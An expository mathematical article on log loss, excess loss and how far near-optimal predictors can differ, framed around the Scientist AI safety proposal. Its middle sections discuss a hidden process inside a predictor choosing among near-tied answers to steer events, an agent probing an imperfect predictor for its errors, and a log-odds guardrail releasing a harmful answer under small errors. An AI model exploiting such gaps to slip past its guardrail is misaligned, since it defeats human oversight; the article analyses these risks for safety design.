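# How much near-optimal predictors can differ under log loss

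## Log loss, excess loss and near-optimal predictors

Log loss scores probabilistic forecasts. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. If it rains, a forecast of 0.9 for rain has a loss of 0.105, a forecast of 0.1 has a loss of 2.303, and a forecast of 0 has an infinite loss. The unit is the nat (one bit is 0.693 nats). Engineers who train neural networks usually call log loss cross-entropy, and *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) describes it as the predominant loss function for deep networks. Language models learn to predict text by lowering it.

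A predictor trained on log loss has one ideal solution, the true probabilities. Training always stops slightly above the lowest possible loss, and many different predictors have that same loss. This matters little if they all stay close to the truth and to one another, because a low loss is then nearly as good as a perfect one. Otherwise, it matters how they differ, because we can't tell from the loss alone which of them training has produced.

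### Splitting the loss in two

A predictor q is a function: for each input x, it assigns a probability q(y|x) to each possible outcome y. The inputs come from a distribution D, and the outcomes follow the true conditional probabilities p(y|x). In weather forecasting, x could be the morning's pressure chart and y whether it rains by evening. The expected log loss of q averages over both. Writing E for the average over inputs from D and Σ for the sum over outcomes, two lines show what it consists of:

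expected log loss = E Σ p(y|x) ln(1/q(y|x))

= E Σ p(y|x) ln(1/p(y|x)) + E Σ p(y|x) ln(p(y|x)/q(y|x))

The first term in the second line is the Shannon entropy of the truth, the uncertainty that remains even for a forecaster who knows p. It does not depend on q. The second term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p||q), which is the expected extra loss from forecasting q when the truth is p.

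KL divergence is never negative, because ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q/p, multiplying by p and summing over the outcomes to which p gives positive probability shows that −KL(p||q) is at most Σq − Σp. Over those outcomes, Σp is 1 and Σq is at most 1 (less if q gives probability to outcomes that p rules out), so KL(p||q) is at least zero, and it equals zero only when q = p. The lowest achievable expected log loss is therefore the entropy, and a predictor's excess loss ε, its expected log loss minus that minimum, is exactly its average KL divergence from the truth.

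Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.3 and the forecast is 0.4. Forecasting 0.3 would give an average daily loss of 0.3 × ln(1/0.3) + 0.7 × ln(1/0.7) = 0.6109 nats. Forecasting 0.4 gives 0.3 × ln(1/0.4) + 0.7 × ln(1/0.6) = 0.6325 nats, an excess of 0.0216 nats. The 0.4 forecast has a lower loss on rainy days (0.916 against 1.204 nats), but its average loss is higher because dry days are more frequent and its loss on them is higher (0.511 against 0.357 nats).

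The order of the two arguments matters. If the truth were 0.4 and the forecast 0.3, the excess would be 0.0226.

### What strict properness does and doesn't settle

Statisticians call a loss strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only at the true probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good and explain it in terms of honesty: a forecaster who wants the best expected score has no incentive to announce anything except what she believes. (They treat scores as rewards, so their forecaster maximises. The sign is the only difference.)

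A similar result holds when forecasts depend on inputs. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, state that under a strictly proper loss, a family of forecasts minimises the expected loss if and only if it matches the true conditional distributions with probability 1 over inputs drawn from D. The minimiser is therefore unique except on inputs that D never produces, where q can be anything without changing the loss.

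Strict properness determines only which forecast minimises the expected loss, so two strictly proper losses can rank wrong forecasts differently. The Brier score, which is also strictly proper, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), and its excess for a yes-or-no question is (q − p)². When the chance of rain is 0.3, a forecast of 0.21 has a lower excess Brier score than a forecast of 0.4 (0.0081 against 0.0100), but a higher excess log loss (0.0223 against 0.0216). Whether a predictor is near-optimal therefore depends on the loss used. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper losses rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data.

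### Two candidates for the truth

So far, p has stood for the actual probabilities in the world, which a learner with limited data can't know. Such a learner can instead use the Bayesian posterior predictive distribution, which averages the forecasts of all the theories under consideration, weighting each theory by its probability given the data. Jeon and Van Roy prove that this forecast is optimal for a learner who has only the data and a prior (the probabilities assigned to theories beforehand). Their proof uses the fact that any forecast's expected divergence from the truth equals that of the posterior predictive plus the KL divergence from the posterior predictive to the forecast.

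Suppose the data leave two equally probable theories of tomorrow's weather, one giving a 0.2 chance of rain and the other 0.4. The posterior predictive is 0.3. Its expected divergence from the correct theory is 0.0242 nats, which only more data could reduce. A forecaster who adopts the second theory and announces 0.4 has an expected divergence of 0.0458 nats. The difference is 0.0216, the same KL(0.3||0.4) as before. The definition of excess loss therefore works equally well with the posterior in place of p. The excess then measures departure from what the evidence supports, though the posterior itself can still be wrong about the world.

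### The near-optimal set, and why ε is never zero

For a tolerance ε, the near-optimal set contains every predictor whose excess loss is at most ε:

{ q : E KL(p(·|x) || q(·|x)) ≤ ε }

For a single yes-or-no question with a true chance of 0.3 and ε = 0.0216, the set is an interval from about 0.211 to 0.4, which extends slightly further above 0.3 than below it. With millions of inputs, the set is a region in a space with at least one dimension per input. ε limits only the average excess loss across inputs, so small errors on every input can use up the same ε as a large error on one.

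At ε = 0 the set shrinks to p, apart from inputs that D never produces. Real predictors don't reach zero, for several reasons.

One reason a predictor can fall short of the optimum is that its training data are finite. If the true chance of rain is 0.3 each day but it rained on 34 of the last 100 days, the constant forecast with the lowest average loss on those days is 0.34. Its excess loss is 0.0036 nats, even though nothing went wrong in the optimisation.

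The model class may also be too small. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.2 in summer and 0.4 in winter, the seasons are equally long, and the predictor can't use the date. Its best forecast is 0.3 all year, and more data can't reduce the resulting excess loss of 0.0242 nats. Jeon and Van Roy think large language models are in a similar position. They take the steady gains from training bigger models on more data as a sign that the processes that generate the data are more complex than the models.

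Optimisation can also introduce error, because computing a posterior exactly means summing over an exponentially large number of alternative explanations, and a network has to approximate that sum. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe two ways the approximation can fail. Training can miss a whole cluster of probable theories because it never explored that region, or it can find the cluster but get the probabilities within it slightly wrong. They expect the second kind of error to be easier to handle, since methods exist for estimating how far off a trained predictor is.

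Predictors usually output probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so even with unlimited effort they have at least a little excess loss on questions where the correct probability is exactly 1, such as whether a proved theorem is true. A forecast of 0.999 on such a question has an excess loss of about 0.001 nats. Forecasts closer to 1 reduce this loss but never eliminate it.

The training loss alone is not enough to determine ε. If a forecaster's average loss is 0.6325 nats, calculating the excess also requires knowing that the entropy is 0.6109 nats, and for something like human text the entropy is unknown.

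### Why uniqueness is not enough

The size of the near-optimal set matters most to arguments that depend on a single optimum. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators make one such argument for Scientist AI, a proposed system that would assign probabilities to statements about the world and have no goals of its own. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI's training objective is "globally minimised by the Bayesian predictor".

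In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues want each question to have only one valid probability. If several answers satisfied the objective equally well, a hidden process inside the system could choose among them to influence events, for example by picking whichever self-fulfilling prophecy suited its goals. They identify one case where several answers do satisfy the objective. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if the condition has probability zero, the ratio is 0/0 and any answer satisfies the objective. They propose excluding contradictory questions. The solution is unique for the remaining questions, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that finite compute leaves "room for unexpected behavior", which they hope to contain with confidence intervals and guardrails.

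In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalize the idea by requiring the training objective to be zero at the Bayesian posterior and positive at every other predictor. The objective need not be log loss. The average KL divergence from the posterior would meet the requirement, provided that every question the predictor can face has some weight in the average. Because the target is the posterior given a fixed dataset, a shortage of data changes the target rather than adding excess loss. The remaining excess loss comes from limits on compute and on what the network can represent.

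A positive loss can be arbitrarily small. A predictor that differs from the posterior in some alarming way could have a loss of only one millionth. How much a predictor can differ at such a small loss depends on the curvature of log loss, and in particular on whether it is strongly convex (curving upward at least as fast as some fixed quadratic). If log loss is nearly flat around its minimum, very different predictors can have almost the same loss, and the worry about ties returns as a worry about near-ties. Bengio and colleagues treat the exact minimum as the easy case. They also ask whether training can pass through dangerous predictors at positive loss on the way there, and they answer with a separate theorem about how rare such predictors are at each level of loss.

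Bengio said in the 80,000 Hours interview that neural nets are "never going to be perfect". It matters where their errors lie because, as he pointed out, a clever agent supervised by an imperfect predictor could search for the questions that the predictor gets wrong.

### Two ways to measure a difference

Any claim about how wide the near-optimal set is needs a unit, and the choice of unit can change the answer completely.

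Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For a yes-or-no question, it is the gap between the two forecasts, so 0.3 and 0.4 are 0.1 apart. Total variation also limits how much the expected payoff of a bet can differ between two forecasts. If the payoffs all lie between 0 and 100 pounds, a total variation of 0.009 changes the expected payoff by at most 90 pence.

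The log-odds, or logit, of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale 0.3 becomes −0.847 and 0.4 becomes −0.405, a distance of 0.442. The same change in probability produces a larger change in log-odds near 0 or 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.509 changes the log-odds by 0.036, while going from 0.001 to 0.01, the same distance in total variation, changes it by 2.31, about 64 times as much. Total variation can never exceed 1, but a difference in log-odds has no upper limit, so a set of predictors can be close together in total variation and very far apart in log-odds.

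Models can't be trained on total variation directly. Total variation and KL divergence are both φ-divergences, a family of distance-like measures, and Waghmare and Ziegel report that KL is the only one that corresponds to a proper loss. A bound on excess log loss therefore has to be converted before it limits an error in either unit.

The guardrail in the 2026 Scientist AI design compares the predicted log-odds of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it abstains, and it withholds the answer when the increase reaches a threshold. With an illustrative threshold of 1, an answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.001 to 0.01 is well over the threshold. A predictor that put both probabilities at 0.001 would be wrong about the second by only 0.009 in total variation, but the guardrail would release the answer.

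## Where log loss is strongly convex and where it is not

Mathematicians use three grades of convexity to describe how a function curves.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A round bowl is convex, and so is a trough with a long flat bottom. A strictly convex function, unlike the trough, has no straight stretches, so it has at most one lowest point. A strongly convex function curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola, everywhere and in every direction. For smooth functions, this means the second derivative never falls below some positive number m, called the modulus. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) shows that the height of any point above the minimum is at least m/2 times its squared distance from the minimiser. With a modulus of 1, a point that is 0.0001 above the minimum is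 at most about 0.014 away from the minimiser.

Strong convexity can fail at a function's minimum or only far from it. The function x⁴ is flat at its minimum, x = 0, where its second derivative, 12x², is zero, and a point 0.1 away is only 0.0001 higher. The function eˣ − x isn't strongly convex either, because its second derivative, eˣ, approaches zero far to the left. But at its minimum, also x = 0, the second derivative is 1, so near there the function rises about as fast as a parabola. When ε is small, the near-optimal set is wide only if the function is flat at its minimum.

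Log loss on a single observed outcome is not strongly convex, because it depends only on the probability of that outcome and doesn't change when probability shifts among the others. The expected loss averages over every outcome that could occur, so it can curve in directions where the loss on one outcome is flat. The textbook considers a more general loss, −ln(r·x), for an investor who splits her wealth across assets in proportions x and receives returns r. It describes this function as "quite far from being strongly convex" because it curves in only one direction. Log loss on an observed outcome is the special case where one asset returns 1 and the others return nothing.

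### Second derivatives in the stated probabilities

For a single input with true probabilities p₁, p₂, … and forecast q₁, q₂, …, the expected log loss is −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ. Its first derivative with respect to qᵢ is −pᵢ/qᵢ and its second derivative is pᵢ/qᵢ². The mixed derivatives are zero because each term contains only one qᵢ.

A forecast has to sum to 1, so any change v must raise some probabilities and lower others by the same total. The curvature in that direction, meaning the second derivative along v, is

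Σ pᵢvᵢ²/qᵢ²

No outcome contributes negative curvature, so the expected log loss is convex in the forecast for any true distribution. An outcome contributes little curvature if its true probability is small but the forecast gives it a substantial probability.

With two outcomes there is only one direction to move in, because whatever the forecast takes from "rain" it gives to "dry". Writing q for the forecast chance of rain and p for the true chance, the curvature per unit of q is p/q² + (1−p)/(1−q)². The first term falls as q rises and the second grows, so the sum is lowest where p/q³ = (1−p)/(1−q)³. Solving for q and substituting it back gives a minimum curvature of

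(p^(1/3) + (1−p)^(1/3))³

The minimum curvature over all forecasts q is 4 when the true chance of rain p is 0.5, and it falls towards 1 as p approaches 0 or 1. When p is 0.3, the minimum is 3.78, at a forecast of 0.43. If rain is certain, the loss is −ln q and its curvature is 1/q², which is at least 1. Log loss on yes-or-no questions is therefore strongly convex in the stated probability, with a modulus of 1 whatever the true chance. The predictor in the Scientist AI design answers only questions of this kind, since each query asks whether a statement is true.

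### Three or more outcomes

With a third outcome, log loss can be nearly flat in some directions. Suppose a desert town has a 0.9998 chance of a dry day, a 0.0001 chance of hail and a 0.0001 chance of snow. A very bad forecaster announces 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If she then moves half of the snow probability to hail, announcing 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, her expected loss rises by only 0.00003 nats, because hail and snow almost never happen. The curvature in that direction is 0.00125.

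By the same minimisation as before, the lower limit of the curvature between outcomes 2 and 3 is (p₂^(1/3) + p₃^(1/3))³, which is at most four times their combined true probability. This limit goes to zero as the truth approaches certainty on another outcome, so no single modulus works for every truth. If every outcome has a positive probability, the loss still has a modulus for that particular truth of at least the smallest pᵢ, because no qᵢ can exceed 1. The problem requires two improbable outcomes, because moving probability to or from a single improbable outcome also changes the probability of a likelier one.

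In *The Convexity and Design of Composite Multiclass Losses*, Reid, Williamson and Sun (2012) call a loss convex if its expected value is convex in q for every truth, and point out that this holds exactly when the loss on each separate outcome is convex. The expected loss is a weighted average of these separate losses and equals one of them when an outcome is certain, so it is enough to check the certain cases. Likewise, a modulus of strong convexity that holds for every truth must hold for −ln qᵢ alone. With two outcomes −ln qᵢ has a modulus of 1, but with three or more it is not strongly convex.

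When a dry day is certain, the expected loss is not even strictly convex. The forecasts (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), and every mixture of the two, have the same expected loss of 0.105 nats. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (2018) lists strict convexity and strict properness together as properties of log loss, but for the whole forecast, they hold under different conditions. The expected loss is strictly convex only if at most one outcome is impossible. Log loss is always strictly proper, and even when a dry day is certain, only the forecast (1, 0, 0) brings the expected loss to zero.

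### Curvature at the true probabilities

In the desert example, the loss is nearly flat between hail and snow at a forecast with an excess loss of about 1.6 nats, which is far from near-optimal. Near the truth, small probabilities instead increase the curvature, which is Σ vᵢ²/pᵢ at q = p. For shifts of probability between hail and snow, the curvature is 20,000 at the true forecast and 0.00125 at the bad one.

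The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a lower bound that holds for every p with no zero entries. *Structured Prediction with Projection Oracles* (2019) uses the same step in a proof about entropy:

(Σ|vᵢ|)² = (Σ (|vᵢ|/√pᵢ) × √pᵢ)² ≤ Σ vᵢ²/pᵢ × Σ pᵢ = Σ vᵢ²/pᵢ

The sum Σ|vᵢ| is the 1-norm of the displacement, which is twice the total variation between the old forecast and the new one. At the truth, the curvature is therefore at least the squared 1-norm, however lopsided the true probabilities are. (Pinsker's inequality extends the corresponding lower bound on excess loss to forecasts at any distance.)

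If an answer is exactly certain, some of these fractions become 0/0, but the loss rises even faster. Taking probability t away from the correct answer raises the loss by −ln(1−t), which is at least t, so the rise starts out linear instead of quadratic. The flat segments also shrink as the loss falls. All forecasts that give the certain answer 0.9 have an excess of 0.105 nats, but no two of them are more than 0.1 apart in total variation. At an excess of 0.001 nats, two forecasts on the same flat segment can differ by at most about 0.001. As a function of the stated probabilities, log loss therefore resembles eˣ − x. It isn't strongly convex, but the failure occurs away from the minimum and doesn't by itself make the near-optimal set wide.

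Log loss also has a weaker property, called exp-concavity, that holds everywhere. Its curvature in any direction is at least the square of its slope in that direction, because the average of the squares of vᵢ/qᵢ, weighted by pᵢ, is never less than the square of their average. *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning* (2026) derives exp-concavity for the investor's loss −ln(r·x) from the fact that e^(−loss) equals r·x, which is linear. According to *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, exp-concavity is enough for a good algorithm's total loss over T rounds to exceed that of the best fixed choice by an amount that grows only like ln T. Strong convexity gives the same growth in T, but under exp-concavity the bound is also proportional to the number of dimensions.

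### The same loss in log-odds

Neural networks usually output log-odds, which a fixed formula then converts into probabilities. If z is the log-odds of the forecast q, the expected two-outcome loss has first derivative q − p and second derivative q(1−q) with respect to z. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Networked Information Aggregation* (2026) does this calculation and concludes that the loss is convex everywhere but strongly convex only on a bounded domain. The second derivative is 0.25 at q = 0.5, about 0.001 at q = 0.001, and approaches zero as q approaches 0 or 1.

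The loss can also be this flat at its minimum, q = p, where its curvature in log-odds is p(1−p). This is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. Overstating the log-odds by 1 raises the expected loss by 0.12 nats if the true chance is 0.5, but by only 0.0007 nats if it is 0.001. Near-optimal predictions can therefore differ widely in log-odds even when they are close in probability.

When p is 0 or 1, no finite log-odds z minimises the loss. If p = 1, the slope is q − 1, which is negative at every finite z, so the loss keeps falling as z grows, from 0.000045 nats at z = 10 to 0.000000002 nats at z = 20. In the 2026 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues accommodate this by treating answers of exactly 0 or 1 as boundary points that a trained predictor can approach but never reach. They require that any sequence of predictors whose training objective approaches its minimum converge to the posterior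 on every query.

Exp-concavity also weakens in log-odds coordinates. If the forecast gave the observed outcome probability q, the ratio of curvature to squared slope is q/(1−q), which is close to zero for a confident mistake. *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning* therefore assumes a bounded range. If the log-odds stay between −B and B, the ratio is at least e^(−B), or about 0.0009 for B = 7.

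Changing coordinates doesn't change which predictors are near-optimal. Reid and colleagues separate the loss, which controls the statistical properties, from the link function (here, the conversion between probabilities and log-odds), which they call "essentially just a parametrisation". The choice of link still affects training. In a small experiment, they kept log loss fixed and trained boosted classifiers with five different links on 4,800 points from three overlapping clusters. Test accuracy after a given number of boosting rounds depended on the link. In deep networks, the loss is generally not convex in the weights, whichever link is used.

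### A whole predictor

Because a predictor's expected loss is an average over inputs, changing only the forecast on an input x with frequency D(x) has a curvature of

D(x) × Σ pᵢvᵢ²/qᵢ²

Suppose a yes-or-no question makes up one millionth of the training distribution and the true probability of "yes" is 0.5. At that probability, the expected log loss on the question alone has a curvature of 4, but the question's prediction contributes a curvature of only 0.000004 to the loss averaged over the whole distribution. With n inputs, at least one has a frequency of 1/n or less, however the designer chooses the training distribution. No single positive modulus of strong convexity holds for every distribution, and a distribution that includes inputs of arbitrarily small frequency has no positive modulus at all.

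This flatness remains at the minimum, unlike the flat segments for answers that are certain. It also depends on how we measure the distance between predictors. If the distance is the average over D of the squared differences between their forecasts, the factor D(x) appears on both sides of the strong convexity inequality, and the loss for yes-or-no questions again has a modulus of 1. The loss is then strongly convex with respect to this distance, but it still constrains forecasts on rare inputs only loosely.

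### Strongly proper losses

Some papers call log loss "strongly proper", which sounds like "strongly convex". *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (Agarwal, 2012) introduced the term for yes-or-no questions. A loss is λ-strongly proper if, for every truth p and every forecast q, the excess loss is at least (λ/2)(p − q)². Agarwal proved that, under mild conditions, this is equivalent to the lowest achievable loss being λ-strongly concave in p. For log loss, the lowest achievable loss is the entropy. The second derivative of the negative entropy is 1/(p(1−p)), which is at least 4, so log loss is 4-strongly proper and its excess is at least 2(p − q)². If the true chance of rain is 0.3 and the forecast is 0.4, this lower bound is 0.02 nats and the actual excess is 0.0216 nats.

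The two kinds of curvature come from the two arguments of KL(p||q), which is the height at p of the convex negative entropy curve above its tangent at q. When p moves and q is fixed, the curvature is that of the negative entropy, which is at least 4. When q moves and p is fixed, the tangent changes, and the curvature is p/q² + (1−p)/(1−q)², which can be close to 1. *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018) describes this structure for proper losses in general. The excess of each proper loss is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex curve and its tangent, and it is convex in q only when the loss itself is convex.

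Strong properness therefore gives a better bound than convexity in q. It guarantees an excess of at least 2(p − q)² whatever the true chance. With a true chance of 0.3, the modulus of convexity is 3.78, which guarantees at least 1.89(p − q)². With a true chance of 0.001, the modulus is 1.33 and the guarantee falls to 0.66(p − q)².

It also holds with three or more outcomes, where no single modulus of convexity in q works for every truth. *Classification Under Ambiguity* (2021) extends the definition by measuring the gap between truth and forecast in the 1-norm. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) gives the modulus of negative entropy in that norm as 1. This agrees with Agarwal's 4, because the 1-norm of the gap on a yes-or-no question is twice the difference in probability, and squaring that gives the factor of 4.

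Reid and colleagues' results connect the entropy's curvature to the loss's flatness in log-odds. Each proper loss has a matching coordinate, its canonical link, in which its curvature is the reciprocal of the curvature of its negative minimum expected loss. For log loss, the canonical link is the log-odds and the negative minimum expected loss is the negative entropy, which has curvature 1/(q(1−q)). The loss therefore has curvature q(1−q) in log-odds, so it is flat near q = 0 and q = 1, where the entropy curves sharply.

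A strictly proper loss need not be strongly proper. Agarwal shows how to turn a suitable concave function into a proper loss with that function as its minimum expected loss. Applied to 1 − (p − 0.5)⁴, this produces a strictly proper loss under which forecasting 0.5 when the truth is 0.6 has an excess of only 0.0001. Under log loss, an excess of 0.0001 nats allows an error of at most 0.0071. Bao and Takatsu (2024), in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, proved for a broad class of strictly proper losses that the guaranteed limit on error can't shrink faster than the square root of the excess. Strongly proper losses such as log loss already achieve this rate, so no other loss in that class can have a faster one.

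### The Brier score

The Brier score has constant curvature in the stated probabilities. Its excess on a yes-or-no question is (q − p)², so its curvature in q is 2 for every truth p and every forecast q. With more outcomes, the excess is the squared Euclidean distance between forecast and truth (*Proper Calibeating*, 2026), and the curvature is still 2 in every direction. The formula is symmetric in p and q, so the Brier score is strongly convex and strongly proper with the same constant.

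Log loss penalises small errors in probability more heavily near 0 and 1. At p = 0.001 its curvature is about 1,001, against 2 for the Brier score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) finds that the minimum loss has greater curvature under log loss than under the Brier score at every probability, and concludes that training on log loss yields forecasts at least as useful for any later decision. The comparison assumes that learning requires the same resources under both losses, and it depends on their scale. Multiplying the Brier score by 10 raises its curvature to 20, which is greater than that of log loss near even odds.

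The Brier score is not convex in the log-odds z. If the true answer is certainly yes, its curvature in z is negative for every forecast below one third. At a forecast of 0.001 its slope in z is only −0.002, whereas the slope of log loss is −0.999. A network trained on the Brier score therefore gets almost no gradient to correct its most confident mistakes.

The Brier score has the practical advantage of staying finite. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, offers both scores as rewards and sets a floor of 0.001 on the probability used in the log score. The floor prevents infinite penalties, but it also makes the log score improper. If an event has a true chance of 0.0005, a forecaster who reports 0 has an expected loss about 0.0005 nats lower than one who reports the true chance. The Brier score needs no floor and remains strictly proper at probabilities of 0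 and 1.

Input frequency scales the curvature of both losses in the same way. The expected Brier score is an average over D, so its curvature on a single yes-or-no question x is 2D(x). For the question that makes up one millionth of the training distribution, the curvature is 0.000002, which is half that of log loss on the same question at a true probability of 0.5.

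## How far a near-optimal forecast can be from the true probabilities

Suppose that on a single input the true probabilities are p and the forecast q has an excess loss of at most ε. The excess on one input is KL(p||q), and Pinsker's inequality converts it into a limit on total variation (TV), the largest error in the probability of any event:

KL(p||q) ≥ 2 TV², so TV ≤ √(ε/2)

With ε = 0.02 nats, the forecast probability of every event is within 0.1 of the true probability, and with ε = 0.0002 it is within 0.01. The bound is proportional to the square root of ε, so a bound ten times smaller requires an excess loss a hundred times smaller. Two near-optimal forecasts can err in opposite directions, so they can differ from each other by up to twice these amounts.

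### Proving Pinsker's inequality

On a yes-or-no question, TV is |q − p|, and the inequality is the same one that strong properness gave. It also has a short direct proof. Hold p fixed and compare KL(p||q) with 2(q − p)² as q changes. Both are zero at q = p. Their derivatives with respect to q are

(q − p)/(q(1−q)) and 4(q − p)

Since q(1−q) is at most 1/4, the derivative of KL with respect to q has the same sign as the derivative of 2(q − p)² and is at least as large in magnitude. Both functions are zero at q = p, so KL is never less than 2(q − p)².

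The two-outcome proof extends to longer lists by merging the outcomes into two groups. Let A be the set of outcomes that the forecast underrates. TV is the true probability of A minus its forecast probability, because A includes every positive difference. Merging leaves a yes-or-no question about whether the outcome falls in A. The original KL equals the KL on this question plus an average of the KLs within the two groups. That average is never negative, so the original KL is at least the merged KL, which is at least 2 TV² by the two-outcome proof.

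For example, suppose the true chances of dry weather, rain and snow are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the forecast gives them 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The forecast is too low only for dry weather, by 0.1, so TV is 0.1. The KL is 0.0207 nats. Merging rain and snow into "not dry" lowers it to 0.0204, which is still above Pinsker's minimum of 0.02. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) uses this reduction to two outcomes to prove several inequalities of the same kind.

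*On f-Divergences* (2018) notes that the factor of 2 in Pinsker's inequality is the best possible. For example, if the true chance is 0.5, a forecast has an excess of at most ε exactly when it is within ½√(1 − e^(−2ε)) of 0.5. For ε = 0.02 that distance is 0.099, just under the limit of 0.1 given by Pinsker's inequality.

### Large excess losses

Pinsker's inequality gives no information once ε reaches 2, because √(ε/2) is then at least 1 and TV can't exceed 1 anyway. A predictor with a low average loss can still have an excess this large on an infrequent input. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which the statisticians Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber published in the late 1970s, gives a limit below 1 for every finite ε:

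TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−ε))

The proof uses the sum Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is 1 when the two distributions agree and 0 when they have no outcome in common. The smaller of pᵢ and qᵢ sums to 1 − TV over all outcomes, and the larger sums to 1 + TV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of Σ√(pᵢqᵢ) is at most (1 − TV)(1 + TV) = 1 − TV². The sum is also the average of √(qᵢ/pᵢ) under p. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the sum is at least e^(−KL/2). Squaring this lower bound and combining it with the upper bound gives e^(−KL) ≤ 1 − TV².

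For small ε this limit is close to √ε, about 1.41 times Pinsker's. It becomes tighter than Pinsker's when ε passes about 1.6, according to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024). *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) lists the original alongside a simpler version by the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov, TV ≤ 1 − ½e^(−ε). Gerchinovitz and colleagues tighten that version by replacing the ½ with e^(−1/e), or about 0.69. At ε = 2 the original limit is 0.930, Tsybakov's is 0.932 and the tightened version is 0.906. These limits are fairly close to what is possible, since a forecaster who gives a probability of only 0.135 to an answer that is certain has an excess of 2 nats and a TV of 0.865.

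### Answers that are certain or nearly certain

When one answer is certain, a forecast with total variation t has the excess loss −ln(1−t) found earlier. An excess of at most ε therefore means

TV ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) ≤ ε

This holds for any number of outcomes. The error is now at most about ε instead of about √ε. With ε = 0.0002, the forecast is within about 0.0002 of the true probabilities, a bound 50 times tighter than the one from Pinsker's inequality.

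Most questions have answers that are neither certain nor evenly balanced. A refined version of Pinsker's inequality covers the range between, and it follows from the derivative of KL used above. If q is greater than p, KL(p||q) is the integral of (t − p)/(t(1−t)) as t runs from p to q. The denominator is never more than q, so the integral is at least (q − p)²/(2q). If q is less than p, the same reasoning gives at least (p − q)²/(2p). Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, a textbook, states a slightly stronger form and derives limits on q from it:

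p − √(2pε) ≤ q ≤ p + √(2pε) + 2ε

The two terms are equal at p = 2ε, and the square-root term dominates when p is much larger than ε. When p is zero, only the 2ε term remains, which is about twice the exact limit. When p is near 1, the same limits apply with 1 − p in place of p.

These limits are convenient but not exact. No simple formula gives the exact endpoints for every p, but a binary search finds them quickly because KL is convex in q. The table shows these endpoints for ε = 0.001, and its last two columns give the largest error that each inequality allows.

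| True probability p | Lowest q | Highest q | Largest error | Pinsker | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4777 | 0.5223 | 0.0223 | 0.0224 | 0.0336 |
| 0.1 | 0.0871 | 0.1139 | 0.0139 | 0.0224 | 0.0161 |
| 0.01 | 0.00618 | 0.01512 | 0.00512 | 0.0224 | 0.00647 |
| 0.001 | 0.000159 | 0.00314 | 0.00214 | 0.0224 | 0.00341 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | 0.0224 | 0.00200 |

The largest possible error falls by a factor of 22 between even odds and certainty. Pinsker's limit stays the same throughout because it has to cover the worst case, which is close to p = 0.5. The refined limit is better in the lower rows but worse at even odds. (The interval at p = 0.001 is narrow in absolute terms, though its top is about 20 times its bottom.)

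People who use a forecast usually see q but not p, so they need limits on p given q. Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove such a bound, due to Ordentlich and Weinberger, in which the factor of 2 becomes ln((1−q)/q)/(1−2q). This factor is 2 at q = 0.5 and 6.9 at q = 0.001. No larger factor that depends only on q would hold for every p. The bound can still be loose when ε is small, because the factor is determined by the case p = 1 − q, which is on the other side of 0.5 from q. For a forecast of 0.001 with ε = 0.001, the bound allows a true probability of up to 0.013, while solving KL(p||q) = ε for p gives a maximum of 0.0027.

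These inequalities show that a small excess loss implies a small error in probability, but the converse is false. If the true chance is 0.01, a forecast of 0 is off by only 0.01 but has an infinite expected loss. A forecast of 0.5 is off by 0.49 but has an excess loss of 0.637 nats, so it scores better under log loss.

The distance between a near-optimal forecast and the true probabilities matters when a model class doesn't contain the truth and the choice in training is among imperfect predictors. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (Li, Han and Jun, 2026) shows that minimizing log loss can then select a predictor whose average error stays well above zero, even as the best available predictor gets arbitrarily close to the truth. Keeping all forecasts between 0.25 and 0.75 reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In one of the paper's constructions with two predictors, the better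 one can have an average error of 0.0001 while the other has an average error of 0.005 but a lower log loss.

### Other losses and the square-root rate

Pinsker's inequality is specific to log loss. Bao and Takatsu ask which losses have any guarantee of this kind. They look for a function ψ, shrinking to zero as its argument does, such that

distance between p and q ≤ ψ(excess loss), for every truth p and every forecast q

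For questions with finitely many outcomes and proper losses that are infinite only when the forecast gave the observed outcome probability zero, a useful ψ exists if and only if the loss is strictly proper. Strict properness is necessary because without it, some wrong forecast has zero excess loss, so a low excess can't rule that forecast out.

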